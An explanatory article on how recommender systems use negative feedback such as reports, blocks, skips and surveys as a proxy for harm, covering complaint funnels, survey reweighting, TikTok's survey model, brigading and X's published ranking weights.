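# Negative feedback as a proxy for harm in recommender systems

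## What negative feedback is and why it stands in for harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on a streaming service or products in an online shop. Users supply much of the evidence about what the system should not have shown when they report a post, block an account, tap "not interested" or swipe a video away after a second. Operators collect these signs of displeasure, known as negative feedback, and often treat them as a measure of harm. Displeasure is not the same as harm, though, and neither reaches an operator's records directly.

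### How a feed works

A large platform has too many items to assess them all on every visit, so it narrows them in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses a quick, rough method to retrieve a manageable set of plausible items. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Ranking scores each candidate for the particular user and context. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for secondary aims, such as variety.

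To rank, a typical system estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on the item, then combines the estimates. X (2026), in the published code of its "For You" feed, uses a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The score gives positive weight to predicted likes, reposts and shares, and negative weight to predicted blocks, mutes and reports. The software sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. Each showing of an item to a user counts as one impression. A post can therefore rank lower in someone's feed because the model predicts that this person would complain about it, even if nobody has yet.

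Recommender systems usually give most of the weight in ranking to engagement, meaning actions a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent watching. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders care less about engagement itself than about retention, which is whether users keep coming back, and that they rank by engagement because it helps retention. Longer visits also sell more advertisements, and engagement is easy to measure. Users may benefit too. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

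A log of clicks and replies doesn't record the reasons for them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to posts because they are angry, click to find out what a vague headline meant, or watch something because it tempts them. A system that counts all of this as interest will supply more of the content that prompts it. Engagement also captures only the immediate reaction. Cunningham compares this to selling apples purely on their looks, which would leave shoppers with attractive but bland apples. Ranking by immediate reaction works reasonably well for jokes and pictures, which people can judge on the spot, but badly for factual claims, because a false claim can be just as intriguing as a true one.

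Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. When engineers build a system to raise or lower a proxy, they give it a proxy objective. The system then optimizes whatever the log records, which may or may not produce the result the engineers wanted. Negative feedback corrects some of the errors of engagement, but it is also a proxy.

### Negative feedback, explicit and implicit

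Negative feedback is any user signal that an operator reads as displeasure with an item. Explicit negative feedback is a deliberate rejection: a report, block, mute, dislike or "not interested" tap. Implicit negative feedback is behaviour that the operator interprets as rejection, such as a fast skip; *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) also counts abandoning a video early. A complaint is explicit negative feedback in which a user says that something is wrong with an item or account, usually through a report. Tapping "not interested" on a cooking video is explicit negative feedback but not a complaint.

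Implicit signals are far more plentiful than explicit ones but much harder to interpret. A person may skip a video because it disgusts them or because their bus has arrived. Items a user never touched provide even weaker evidence, yet many training methods treat them as negatives. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing such items for training, warns against interpreting the method's output as a customer's unobserved dislike, partly because past exposure affects that output.

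Users have learned how their feeds respond, which complicates the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes people who consciously change their ordinary behaviour to steer recommendations. They may scroll quickly past a post as deliberately as they would tap a button, but the log doesn't show whether a scroll was deliberate.

Even a formal report carries little information. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, studied the reporting tools, or flags, of the main platforms of the time. On Vine, a short-video service that has since closed, users could object to a video but not say why. YouTube offered menus, sub-menus and a text box, yet users still had no proper way to say how serious a problem was, or that a disturbing video should stay up. An operator who simply counts reports therefore gives minor and serious objections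 the same weight.

### Harm

Harm is a setback to the wellbeing or interests of the user or someone else, whether or not anyone notices or objects. This definition is adapted from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who counted only setbacks that result from another person's wrongdoing. It is broader here because a recommender's feed can make someone lose sleep without anybody having wronged them.

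Philosophers disagree about what a person's interests are, which affects how well complaints indicate harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* sets out the main candidates: getting what one wants, having pleasant rather than unpleasant experiences, or having things that are good for people whether or not they want them. On the first view, a user's rejection of an item is close to direct evidence of a setback to their interests. But if some things are bad for people regardless of what they want, a feed can harm a user who enjoys it and would defend it. An operator who relies on complaints leans towards the first view, perhaps unintentionally.

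Recommended content can harm the viewer, for instance by showing graphic violence or encouraging self-harm, but it can also harm someone else. When a feed spreads an intimate image posted without consent, or a stranger's home address, the people who see it may be untroubled, and the person it exposes may never see it. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, list interpersonal harms as a separate class, along with harms to society. Moehring and colleagues describe these systemic harms as widespread, hard to reverse, and damaging to important rights or institutions, and trace them to feedback between the recommender and other people or institutions. Individual viewers are not well placed to report such systemic harms.

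Some harm builds up over many impressions, even when no single one is objectionable. Compulsive use and lost sleep are examples. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also gives the example of a person with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos. Most people could watch any of those videos safely, and a moderator who reviewed them one at a time would probably find nothing to remove.

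### From exposure to complaint

Sociologists of law faced this problem long before platforms did, because courts deal only with the injuries that people bring to them. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) describe what must happen first. An injured person must recognise the injury (naming), then hold someone responsible (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Their example is a shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years and takes his breathlessness for granted. He cannot make a claim until he sees it as an illness. They argue that most injuries drop out at these early stages, before any institution could count them.

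A complaint on a platform has a similar history. A user sees the item and suffers some harm from it. The user has to notice the harm, and attribute it to that item rather than to a bad day or a lack of willpower. Then the user must find the right button and choose to press it, and the platform must record the press. For an item that can do harm, the probability that one exposure leads to a complaint by this route is a product:

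P(complaint | exposure) = P(harm | exposure) × P(notices | harm) × P(attributes | notices) × P(finds button | attributes) × P(presses | finds button) × P(platform records | presses)

Each probability is conditional on every earlier step having happened, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. The table uses illustrative numbers to follow 10,000 impressions of a shocking video and 10,000 impressions of a diet video among people with eating disorders. In this example, both videos do the same amount of harm, measured by the number of impressions that harm the viewer. They differ only in how easily viewers notice the harm and trace it to the video.

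| Step | Shocking video: probability | Impressions left | Diet video: probability | Impressions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure harms the viewer | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Viewer notices | 0.6 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Viewer attributes it to the item | 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Viewer finds the button | 0.5 | 750 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Viewer presses it | 0.1 | 75 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Platform records it | 0.96 | 72 | 0.96 | 2.4 |

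The shocking video harms viewers 5,000 times but draws only 72 complaints, about one for every 70 harms. Most harms can go unrecorded even when no single step is especially weak. For example, if each of the five steps after the harm succeeded 80% of the time, two thirds of harms would still go unrecorded.

Loss on this scale would matter less if it were proportionally the same for every item, because with enough impressions even scarce complaints would show which items were worst. In the table the loss is uneven, and a system that used complaints as its measure of harm would rate the shocking video thirty times worse than the diet video.

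The calculation also explains why a complaint tells an operator more than its absence does. Milli and colleagues build their method on this asymmetry. They treat strong negative feedback, such as Twitter's "See less often" button, as an anchor: given that a user has pressed it, they set the probability that the user valued the item close to zero. They make no matching assumption about users who did not press. In the illustrative figures more than 99% of impressions of the shocking video pass without a complaint, so one quiet impression is hardly evidence of safety. (Their anchor concerns value to the user, moreover, and an item can be worthless to someone without harming them.)

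Operators control some of the steps. When Crawford and Gillespie looked, *The Guardian* accepted a report on a reader's comment only if the complainant typed something in a box. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), on why people flag content, argues that platforms often design flags without enough thought for the users who rely on them. A company can change the number of complaints by moving its report button, without changing the amount of harm.

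Users also complain for reasons the formula leaves out. Some report on behalf of others, and some report what merely offends them. Crawford and Gillespie describe a case in which several Facebook users flagged a still of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed the image, then restored it and apologised.

### The case for using the proxy

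Cost is a large part of the reason to rely on negative feedback. Users produce it through ordinary use of the platform, and Crawford and Gillespie describe them as a volunteer corps of regulators. Paid reviewers could not look at everything on a large platform.

Negative feedback is also specific to the user. A reviewer can decide whether a post breaks a rule, but not whether a recently bereaved user can bear to see it. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) adds that explicit rejection shows a system what to avoid, which a lack of engagement cannot do. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they did not want.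 X's 2026 code still predicts such feedback and counts it against a post.

Negative feedback depends less on language than automatic classifiers do, since they have to process an item's text or speech. A block means the same thing whether the user speaks Tamil or Portuguese. Using this feedback also respects the user's judgement, because nobody at the company has to agree that the blocked account was unpleasant.

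Finally, the operator can act without first deciding what counts as harm. This appeals to companies only partly on principle. Cunningham describes them as under pressure to reduce offensive material but equally anxious not to appear to be judging it, so they like to justify their decisions by pointing to what users prefer. The company still makes some central judgements, because its staff write the list of reasons users can give for a report and decide how many likes outweigh one. In 2014 YouTube also gave selected people and organisations the power to flag up to 20 videos at a time.

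### Learning target, review trigger, success metric

Operators put negative feedback to three uses, and a signal good enough for one may be quite unsuitable for another.

When negative feedback is used as a learning target, a model learns to predict it. X's model, for example, estimates the chance that a user will report a post, and the ranking formula lowers the post's score accordingly. A few complaints can therefore affect the ranking of many items that nobody has complained about, and any mistakes in those complaints affect these items too.

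A user report that triggers human review only has to bring an item to someone's attention. According to Crawford and Gillespie, YouTube and Twitter relied on user reports alone to start a review in 2014, and YouTube looked immediately at reports of sexual content involving minors. X's 2026 code also includes automatic classifiers for spam and rule-breaking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, LinkedIn disclosed in 2023 that it used reports to order its review queue. A mistaken report takes some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can correct the mistake, so it is a less serious failure than a harmful item that nobody reports.

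The most demanding use of negative feedback as a proxy for harm is as a success metric. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) treats a fall in explicit negative feedback as a sign that users are more satisfied. The same fall could follow if users had stopped expecting the button to work, so this interpretation is safe only if the later steps between harm and complaint have stayed the same. It is even less safe when the system was trained on the same signal used to evaluate it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a platform can adopt a metric, from a term in the ranking formula, through tests of a week or two before a launch and team goals over six to twelve months, up to company-wide targets. A count of reports could be used at any of these levels, and a flaw in it has worse consequences at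 higher ones.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) points out that when labels record only whether feedback was positive, many standard tests of ranking quality score an item the user rejected the same as one the user never saw. A model that puts a reported video at the top of the feed then scores no worse than a model that puts an unseen video there.

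## Choosing the signals and correcting for who sends them

Skips, blocks and survey answers can all count as negative feedback, but they record different events and come from different people. An operator who adds them up, or assumes that people who complain are typical of those who don't, will misjudge what users object to and how many object.

### What each signal records

Viewing time alone is weak evidence of whether a skip means rejection. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, covering users who had tapped "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. In 21% of cases, viewing time was zero. The researchers suggest that very short viewing could give early warning of unwanted or harmful content, but the share of a video that users watched had much the same distribution for flagged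 and unflagged videos.

Long viewing is ambiguous too. Some Kuaishou users did not flag a video the first time they saw it but flagged it the second time. They watched it for half a second on average the first time and nearly eleven seconds the second, perhaps because they were examining it before flagging it. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, notes that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether it is true.

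A dislike shows that a user objected to an item, but usually not why. It may express taste, disagreement with the speaker or real distress, and an operator can't tell which from a single tap. In *USM*, a paper on a survey-based model at TikTok, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that dislikes and reports both correlated with survey answers calling a video inappropriate, so dislikes carry some information about more serious objections.

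"Not interested" is a request about future recommendations. Facebook introduced its version in October 2022 as "Show less", and has since renamed it, according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). It can be hard to tell what the user wants less of. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who taps the button on a cousin's post about a new convertible. That person may be tired of cars or of the cousin. Some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same, possibly because they have seen enough of it. Facebook also has an X in the corner of each post, which hides the post and, according to Meta's *User Control*, trains the system to show fewer like it.

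Muting hides posts from an account or posts containing a chosen word, and it doesn't necessarily imply dislike. A fan may mute the name of a television series to avoid spoilers. Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users make similar requests in writing. Meta's examples include programmes the user hasn't watched yet, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

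A block cuts off contact with an account. The user may be reacting to a private message or a quarrel that began off the platform, so the post on screen at the time may be irrelevant. An operator who attributes every block to the last post shown will count some harmless posts as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that filing a report does not necessarily change what the reporter sees afterwards. Someone who reports a video only to get rid of it may be using the wrong tool, and so may someone who taps "not interested" on a video of abuse. De Toni and colleagues warn against merging the two kinds of signal. They also criticise studies that treat any low rating, such as two stars out of five, as a sign that an item was unwanted or harmful.

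In an item-level survey, the operator asks a sample of users a question about one item they have just seen. Unlike a button, a survey lets the operator ask about a specific concern, but the operator has to choose the question and interrupt people to ask it.

### Written instructions to the feed

On 13 October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could tell the feed what they wanted in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt added to an existing tool called Your Algorithm. The tool shows users the topics that the system predicts will interest them and lets them add or remove topics. The control covers the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. After someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, so the user with the cousin could now explain that the problem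 is the cars. Instagram has a related topic control. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Instagram tested it on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page the following April and later to the main feed.

Users can make finer distinctions in a written sentence than with a button. Trattner gives the example of a reader who wants to keep a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, which separates the source from the style of coverage. Facebook uses large language models to interpret what users write and combines the result with its existing signals. A written instruction is therefore one more signal in the ranking, and the user's later behaviour may count against it.

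How long the instruction should last is also unclear. Trattner distinguishes reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice, and argues that an explicit pause should hold for its stated time even if the person reads a related article. Requests on Threads last three days. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports from Meta's engineering blog that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. An analyst who later counts these instructions needs to know which were still in force and to read the reasons for them, because a request for fewer diet videos may come from someone the videos are hurting or from someone who is bored with them.

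Written controls may not reach many more people than buttons do. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of outside researchers and staff from seven large platforms, reported doubts that users would write whole sentences when so few used simpler controls.

### How rare explicit signals are

Published figures on how often people give negative feedback use different denominators, such as users, impressions or positive reactions, so they can't be compared directly. But they all show that deliberate feedback is rare.

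| Signal | Platform and date | How common | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not recommend" or report | Kuaishou, April–May 2022 | About 29% of sampled users used either in a month; 60% of those users flagged fewer than one in 1,000 videos they saw | De Toni and colleagues |
| Negative reactions | Facebook, 2022 | About 0.5% as many as positive reactions | Cunningham and colleagues |
| "Show more" and "Show less" | Facebook, 2022 | A few orders of magnitude rarer than interactions such as likes | Meta |
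| Ranking controls other than "follow" | Most platforms at the workshop, published 2024 | Single percentages of users | Cunningham and colleagues |

The 60% figure for Kuaishou excludes users who gave no negative feedback. When they are included, nearly nine in ten of the sampled users flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. The Mozilla Foundation collected similar data for YouTube, but these exist only in aggregate and without user profiles, so De Toni and colleagues used Kuaishou's data.

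The numbers also depend heavily on design. De Toni and colleagues suggest that Kuaishou's rates are low partly because reaching the two options takes several taps. One platform at the workshop increased use of its controls by up to ten times by making them easier to find. Defaults matter too. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, later quoted in a court case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure can simply be taken as the share of people who want like counts hidden.

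A redesign can also change who complains. A more prominent button will probably attract people who would never have searched for it, and they may object to different things than the people who did.

### Who complains, and who gets asked

Scarce feedback would be manageable on a platform with billions of impressions if the people who sent it were not self-selected. In the Kuaishou data, about 4% of the users who gave any negative feedback flagged at least one in 100 videos they saw. That is more than ten times the rate of anyone in the 60% who flagged fewer than one in 1,000. A raw count gives more influence to people who flag readily and to people who use the platform a lot.

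Users also choose which items to judge. In an experiment cited by Yu and colleagues, Marlin and colleagues compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items that users had picked themselves, and found that the self-selected ratings were not a fair sample of opinion. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a rating exists depends partly on what it would have been.

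So few people used Meta's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons that the usual practice of counting inaction as a negative example would have made its "Show less" model produce very low predictions for many users. Meta instead trained the model only on taps, labeling each one "Show more" or "Show less". The model estimates which button a person would choose if they chose one. Most people rarely press either, so the model extrapolates their estimates from the people who do.

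Randomly placed surveys reduce this self-selection because the platform chooses whom to ask and about which item. They can also reach people who give few other signals. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a research platform for news recommendation, describes surveys as a valuable signal from "passive" users.

Surveys can also expose errors in other signals. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, in which users rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from one to five. Meta had previously inferred interests with simple rules. According to the survey answers, only 48.3% of the videos that these rules identified as matching a user's interests actually did.

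However, most people ignore surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, which amounts to less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Kuaishou shows few surveys because each one interrupts someone. Even choosing whom to ask at random does not make the people who reply a random sample.

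The wording of survey questions also matters. Participants in the workshop had often found that asking "Does this post make you angry?" produced very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, they had trouble getting answers other than four or five. "Worth your time" sets the bar so low that it barely separates good items from excellent ones. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between.

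This sensitivity lets operators steer the result. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. A survey's results are easier to trust if the company chose the wording before it saw which content the answers would demote.

### Weighting the answers

If some people are less likely to answer, an analyst can count each of their answers more heavily. Inverse propensity weighting gives each answer a weight of one divided by the user's response propensity, which is the probability that they answer when asked. An answer from someone with a 50% chance of answering counts as two answers, and one from someone with a 5% chance counts as twenty.

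Suppose a platform surveys two groups of 1,000 users each about a video. Half of group A responds, and 10% of those respondents object to the video. Only 5% of group B responds, and 2% of those respondents object.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Objections | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Weight of each answer | 2 | 20 | |
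| Weighted answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Weighted objections | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The raw objection rate is 51 out of 550, or 9.3%. The weighted rate is 120 out of 2,000, or 6%. The raw figure is too high because group A supplies ten times as many answers as group B, although the groups are the same size. In general, the weighted rate is:

weighted rate = sum over objections of (1 / propensity) ÷ sum over all answers of (1 / propensity)

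The method works because it weights each answer by the inverse of the user's propensity to respond, which offsets differences in response rates. A user with a 5% chance of answering responds one time in twenty, and each response counts twenty times, so every person surveyed counts once on average.

This holds only if the propensities are correct and nobody in the population of interest has a propensity of zero, as *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) sets out. An analyst who estimates the propensities from users' recorded traits must also assume that, among people with the same traits, those who answer hold the same opinions, on average, as those who stay silent.

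*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) corrects for survey nonresponse outside recommender systems. It compares the scientists who answered with everyone contacted, using facts known about both groups, such as field, career length and publication record. It then estimates each person's chance of responding and reweights the answers to match the full group. A platform is in a good position to do the same, since it usually has a long record of behaviour for users who ignore its surveys.

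### TikTok's survey model

Yu and colleagues built this kind of correction into TikTok's recommender. TikTok shows two surveys in the feed. A satisfaction survey asks whether the user liked a recent video, with the options "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". An "inappropriate" survey asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then see a second page asking why, with reasons such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, disgusting or uninteresting.

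Few people see these surveys, so TikTok trains a neural network to predict how anyone would answer them. The network passes information about the user, the video and its creator through shared layers, then splits into separate outputs, called heads. Each head estimates the probability that the user would choose a particular answer. For the satisfaction survey, the network predicts whether the user would choose "I don't like it" rather than either of the other two answers. For the inappropriate survey, each reason on the second page has its own head. The ranking formula adds each prediction to the video's score with its own weight, so TikTok can treat a prediction of "sexually suggestive" differently from a prediction of "uninteresting".

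The network learns only from people who answered. Yu and colleagues express the gap like this, using the satisfaction survey as their example:

P(likes and answers | survey shown) = P(likes | answers) × P(answers | survey shown)

They estimate the last term with a second network, the survey-submit model, trained on whether users who saw a survey answered it. One of its most important inputs is the number of surveys the user has submitted before. When training the main network, they weight each answer by one divided by this predicted probability.

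The correction improved predictions most clearly for users predicted to be least likely to answer the survey. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On the satisfaction survey, weighting raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer.

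For objections to sexual content in that same quarter of cases, the unweighted model predicted an average rate only about 25% of the true one, while the weighted model predicted a little over half the true rate. In the next quarter of cases, the weighted model predicted about 25% too many objections. These comparisons can only use answered surveys, so they test the models on reluctant users who replied, but not on users who never reply.

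In live tests, the weighted model reduced the share of answers calling a video inappropriate by 3.53% and the share objecting to sexual content by 1.44%. When Yu and colleagues also weighted the test answers, the drop in objections to sexual content was 3.9%. This suggests that users who were less likely to answer surveys benefited more than those who were more likely to. However, the weights came from the same survey-submit model used in training, so any error in that model would affect both the training and the test results.

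After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. The fall in reports and dislikes is more persuasive because the model was trained only on survey answers. It is still not fully independent evidence, since the team had used reports and dislikes to judge how well candidate models ranked videos. The effects are small, and Yu and colleagues give only relative changes, not the underlying rates, so it is hard to tell how many bad experiences the model prevented.

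In 2026, Meta reported larger changes from a similar approach. It trained a small model to predict answers to the question about interests, using responses weighted for sampling and non-response. In a test with more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84%, about twenty times the 0.34% fall in violations of the platform's integrity rules. An operator who wants to use a survey model to reduce harm should probably ask about something closer to harm than interests, as TikTok's second survey does.

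### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting corrects only for differences that the platform has measured. Suppose that in group B of the worked example, the people most upset by the video closed the app as soon as it ended and never answered. If 12% of the group's 950 silent members would have objected, and group A's silent members were like those who answered, the true rate across both groups would be nearly 11%. The weighted estimate would still be 6%, which is further from the truth than the raw 9.3%. The survey data would not reveal the mistake, so the operator would need other evidence about silent users, for example from following up a sample of them more persistently or paying them to reply.

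A propensity of zero is worse, because there are no answers to weight. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that answers would reflect a real viewing experience, which is reasonable for measuring satisfaction. But the survey never reaches anyone who swiped away in disgust after two seconds.

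Very large weights make the estimate unstable. In the example, the weighted rate depends heavily on one person in group B. It would have been 5% if that person had not objected, and 7% if one more person in the group had. One extra objection in group A would move it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Real propensities can be far below 5%, and a few answers can then dominate the result.

The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a ceiling on the weights. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists it among the responses to this instability, but describes setting suitable propensities as still a major challenge. In the worked example, a ceiling of 10 changes the estimate to 7.3%, which is steadier but closer to the biased raw rate. Another option is to blend each person's estimated propensity with an average for the whole collection, as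 *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) does for recommendation data. This also gives up some individual detail for stability. An analyst can at least report how much the estimate changes under different ceilings, to show how much it depends on a few people.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users answer surveys at random, but their method does not address this. If someone who rarely answers surveys taps any option just to dismiss one, that meaningless reply will receive a large weight. Kuaishou offers "Uncertain" alongside "Satisfied" and "Dissatisfied", partly to reduce the noise from forced choices.

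### Strategic reporting and brigading

Some users give feedback to influence what other people see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter in which users reported tweets and accounts, or dismissed posts, to benefit themselves, their account or a cause. In brigading, a group of users coordinates to push an item up or down. Rare signals are especially vulnerable to this. If ordinary users report a post once in every 10,000 impressions (an illustrative figure), a post with 100,000 impressions will receive about ten reports. A group of 200 people could add 200 more in an afternoon.

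Platforms have responded by capping how much signals from controls can affect an item. A cap on each account stops one person from filing fifty reports against an enemy, but it does nothing about 200 people who file one each. A cap on the total effect of reports limits the damage from those 200 people, but it also limits the response to a post that really has upset thousands.

Normalisation adjusts a signal for its usual level. An operator might divide a post's reports by its impressions, so that popular posts don't look worse just because more people saw them. It might also give less weight to reports from someone who reports constantly, but this can be unfair to people who report often because they are being harassed. Comparing their reports with the number of abusive posts they receive would be fairer, but the operator would need to know that number already.

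Some platforms have also explored trust scores for individual users. A report from a user with a high score can lower a post's ranking immediately, while a post reported by a user with a low score goes to a human reviewer first. The scores can help identify brigaders too. A natural basis for the score is the share of a user's earlier reports that reviewers upheld. But new accounts would have no record, and a reviewer who didn't understand a dialect or a coded insult would lower the scores of people who reported it correctly. Operators can check for such mistakes by having a second reviewer with the relevant knowledge recheck a sample of rejected reports.

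Agreement among different kinds of people is harder to fake, because a campaign drawn from one political faction or fan community would struggle to imitate it. In 2022 Facebook found that it could identify low-quality sources by adding up negative reactions to each account or page and looking for diversity among the people reacting. Using this signal moved survey measures such as "is this high quality" by more than 2% compared with a control group. But requiring this diversity can hide an objection that only one group has reason to make, such as a complaint about a slur that outsiders do not recognise.

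Random surveys offer more protection, because a campaign cannot choose whom the platform asks. But they are too sparse to replace reports. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a post with 100,000 views would get fewer than ten answers, so an operator judging that post still needs the reports, even though some are dishonest.

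## Putting negative feedback into training and ranking

An operator can lower an item's ranking score when the system predicts a report or block, and can train retrieval models to avoid what users rejected. Both methods are simple in outline but difficult in practice, mostly because a model has to estimate events that may happen once in thousands of impressions, and small errors in those estimates can reorder a feed.

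### X's published weights

The overview of the "For You" code that X published in May 2026 described the score as a weighted combination of predictions but left out the weights. X released them in August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report that the release included the parameters for each signal. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists the values, and Social Media Today gives the same ones, rounded, from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. Twitter had published earlier weights in 2023, before it became X. Tweet Hunter, which sells software to X users, reproduces them.

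| Predicted action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 | August 2026 weight as a multiple of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 10 |
| "Not interested" | -74 (shared) | -43.2 | -86.4 |
| Block | -74 (shared) | -31.2 | -62.4 |
| Mute | -74 (shared) | -58.8 | -117.6 |
| Report | -369 | -234 | -468 |

In 2023 one term covered blocks, mutes and requests to see a post or account less often. The 2026 formula predicts each action separately.

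In August 2026, a predicted report counted 468 times as much as a like, down from 738 times in 2023, but about 47 times as much as a reply, up from 27. If the two models made the same predictions, it would take fewer reports per reply in 2026 to cancel out what a post gained from its replies.

Published weights go out of date quickly. NYU's CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, written when the 2023 code came out, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, twice the later figure. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted soon afterwards that Twitter had already updated the file once, and that the company kept the formula outside the main code because the formula needed frequent adjustment.

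The 2026 weights have also changed, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who tracks them with the help of an AI model. By early December the weight on "not interested" had gone from -43.2 to -55.72, while the weights on reports, mutes and blocks stayed the same. The weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" now offset about 79 likes, down from 86. Mick also found that the public code lacks a switch that controls part of the ranking, so readers of the code can't be sure which features are live.

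### A worked example

Suppose the model makes four predictions about a post and a particular viewer. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the weights are those of August 2026. The last two columns show the same post with the predicted probability of a report four times as high.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Points | Probability, more reports | Points, more reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
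| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| "Not interested" | -43.2 | 0.0005 | -0.0216 | 0.0005 | -0.0216 |
| Report | -234 | 0.0001 | -0.0234 | 0.0004 | -0.0936 |
| Total | | | 0.030 | | -0.040 |

The score reaches zero when the probability of a report is about 2.3 in 10,000, so an extra three reports in 10,000 impressions turn a positive score negative.

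X's software squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a developer's reading of the code. Those posts keep their order relative to one another but fall below every post whose total was not negative. This matters because later steps multiply the score. For example, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. Without the adjustment, that step would raise a score of -0.040 to -0.030 when it was meant to lower it.

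### Why the weights multiply probabilities

X's formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct them.

X also explains in its comment why the negative weights are so large. On average, the predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth that of a like. If it were exactly a thousandth, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term added. With a weight of -0.5, it would subtract only 0.0005, which would have almost no effect on the score.

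Still, 468 describes a real trade-off between likes and reports. Adding up accurate probabilities over many impressions gives the expected number of each action, so a change that brings 100 more expected reports and 46,800 more expected likes across a million impressions leaves the total score unchanged. Rarity explains why the weight on reports must be large, but not why it should be 234 instead of 100 or 1,000, so someone at the company has to decide how many likes justify a report.

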